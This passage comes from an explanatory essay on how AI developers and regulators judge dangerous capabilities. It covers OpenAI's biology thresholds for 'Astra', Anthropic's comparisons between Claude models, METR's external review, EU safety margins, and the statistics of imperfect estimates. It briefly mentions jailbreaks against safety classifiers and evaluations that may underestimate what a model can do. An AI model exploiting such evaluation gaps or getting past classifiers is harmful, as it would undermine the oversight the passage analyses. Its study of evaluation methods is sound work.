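| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
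| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Whether Astra reaches the threshold on the tacit knowledge test depends on how its refusals are counted. Counting them as successes almost certainly overstates its ability, but that error is acceptable when deciding whether to take precautions. OpenAI treats Astra as High based on three of the four results. It acknowledges that laboratory studies might change this conclusion, and the laboratory trial described earlier shows why.

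OpenAI also concludes that Astra is below the Critical level in biology, because it missed the threshold on all four tests for that level. This conclusion needs more support than the first, because OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on what a model can do. A score below the threshold therefore doesn't show that the model's capability is below it. OpenAI ran these tests on a version of Astra that doesn't refuse, but this removes only one source of underestimation.

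### Anthropic's comparisons with earlier models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, because it couldn't rule out that the model would give significant help with biological weapons, according to a published summary of the company's *System card* (2025) for the model.

Anthropic's more recent decisions rely heavily on comparison between models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. It argues that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model.

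Comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 helps because test scores usually rank models more reliably than they measure absolute success rates. But the conclusion about Opus 5.5 can be no more reliable than the earlier judgment about Mythos 5.1. Small differences can also compound. If each of five successive models is 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before, evaluators may call every increase modest, but the fifth model is 3.7 times as likely to succeed as the one they originally judged.

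Anthropic also reports that its internal measures don't show AI doubling the pace of its development in a sustained way, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR's (2026) preliminary outside evaluation of Opus 5.5 used five tasks and ten business days of access. METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The evaluation is useful independent evidence, but it doesn't certify that the model is below a specific threshold.

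For cyberattacks, Anthropic describes temporarily widening the safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) in the classifiers that block dangerous requests. This margin doesn't change the estimate of what the model can do, but it reduces the harm if that estimate is too low. One drawback is that the classifiers also block some legitimate requests.

Anthropic's policy has changed in the same direction. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the February 2026 version puts less weight on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This avoids treating a 0.9% estimate as safe and a 1.1% estimate as dangerous, but it also makes the judgment harder for outsiders to check. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi accepts Anthropic's comparison of that model with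 Mythos but complains that the company is "going on vibes" and that the tests of autonomy are saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to tell them apart.

### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, sets more explicit standards of evidence. It asks for evaluations that are internally valid (the result is correct for the test itself), externally valid (the result holds outside the test) and reproducible. It also asks that elicitation match what realistic attackers could achieve.

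Under the code, developers should also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should account for weak elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments, but the code gives no formula for its size. A developer who took the requirement about historical accuracy literally would need a record of past estimates and outcomes, including errors such as the tenfold one on agent_script.

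The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a group of experts, warns of an "evaluation gap", in which results from pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The report doesn't set requirements.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published a record comparing estimated success rates on dangerous tasks with measured ones, which the code's margin would require. OpenAI has compared predicted and observed rates of misbehavior, but these are different from success rates on dangerous tasks.

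### Is a poor estimate better than none?

Højmark and colleagues take the strictest position. They found no method except full runs that they would trust to estimate or bound an agent's success rate on realistic tasks, and they advise against using the other methods for critical decisions. They still expect the milestone method to work well on a few tasks whose steps have a fixed order.

Their advice is hard to follow for the most dangerous tasks, where full runs may be too expensive or unethical. Developers still have to decide, and without an estimate they would rely on expert opinion. The experts who forecast the laboratory trial were far off too. This is the main argument for using an imperfect estimate, and it is a good one as long as the estimate doesn't make people overconfident.

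An example shows how much an imperfect method can contribute. Suppose a developer thinks an agent has a 20% chance of being above the threshold. The method correctly classifies 95% of agents that are below the threshold, but it misclassifies half of those above it as below.

| Method's result | Chance that the agent is above the threshold |
|---|---|
| No estimate yet | 20% |
| Below the threshold | 12% |
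| Above the threshold | 71% |

Both results are useful to the developer. An "above" result could justify delaying the release. A "below" result lowers the chance of danger to 12%, but in the earlier example safeguards were worth installing at any chance above 2%, so the developer should still install them.

A "below" result would bring the chance that an agent is above the threshold down to 2% only if the method misses at most about 8% of the agents that are above it. To show this with 95% confidence, evaluators would need nearly 40 harmless test cases with success rates known to be above the threshold, and the method would have to miss none of them. Most of those rates should be close to the threshold, where misses are likely. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, all ten tasks had observed success rates above 1%. With 1% as the threshold, the milestone method's upper bound missed only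 one task, agent_script, but that was the only task with a rate near 1%.
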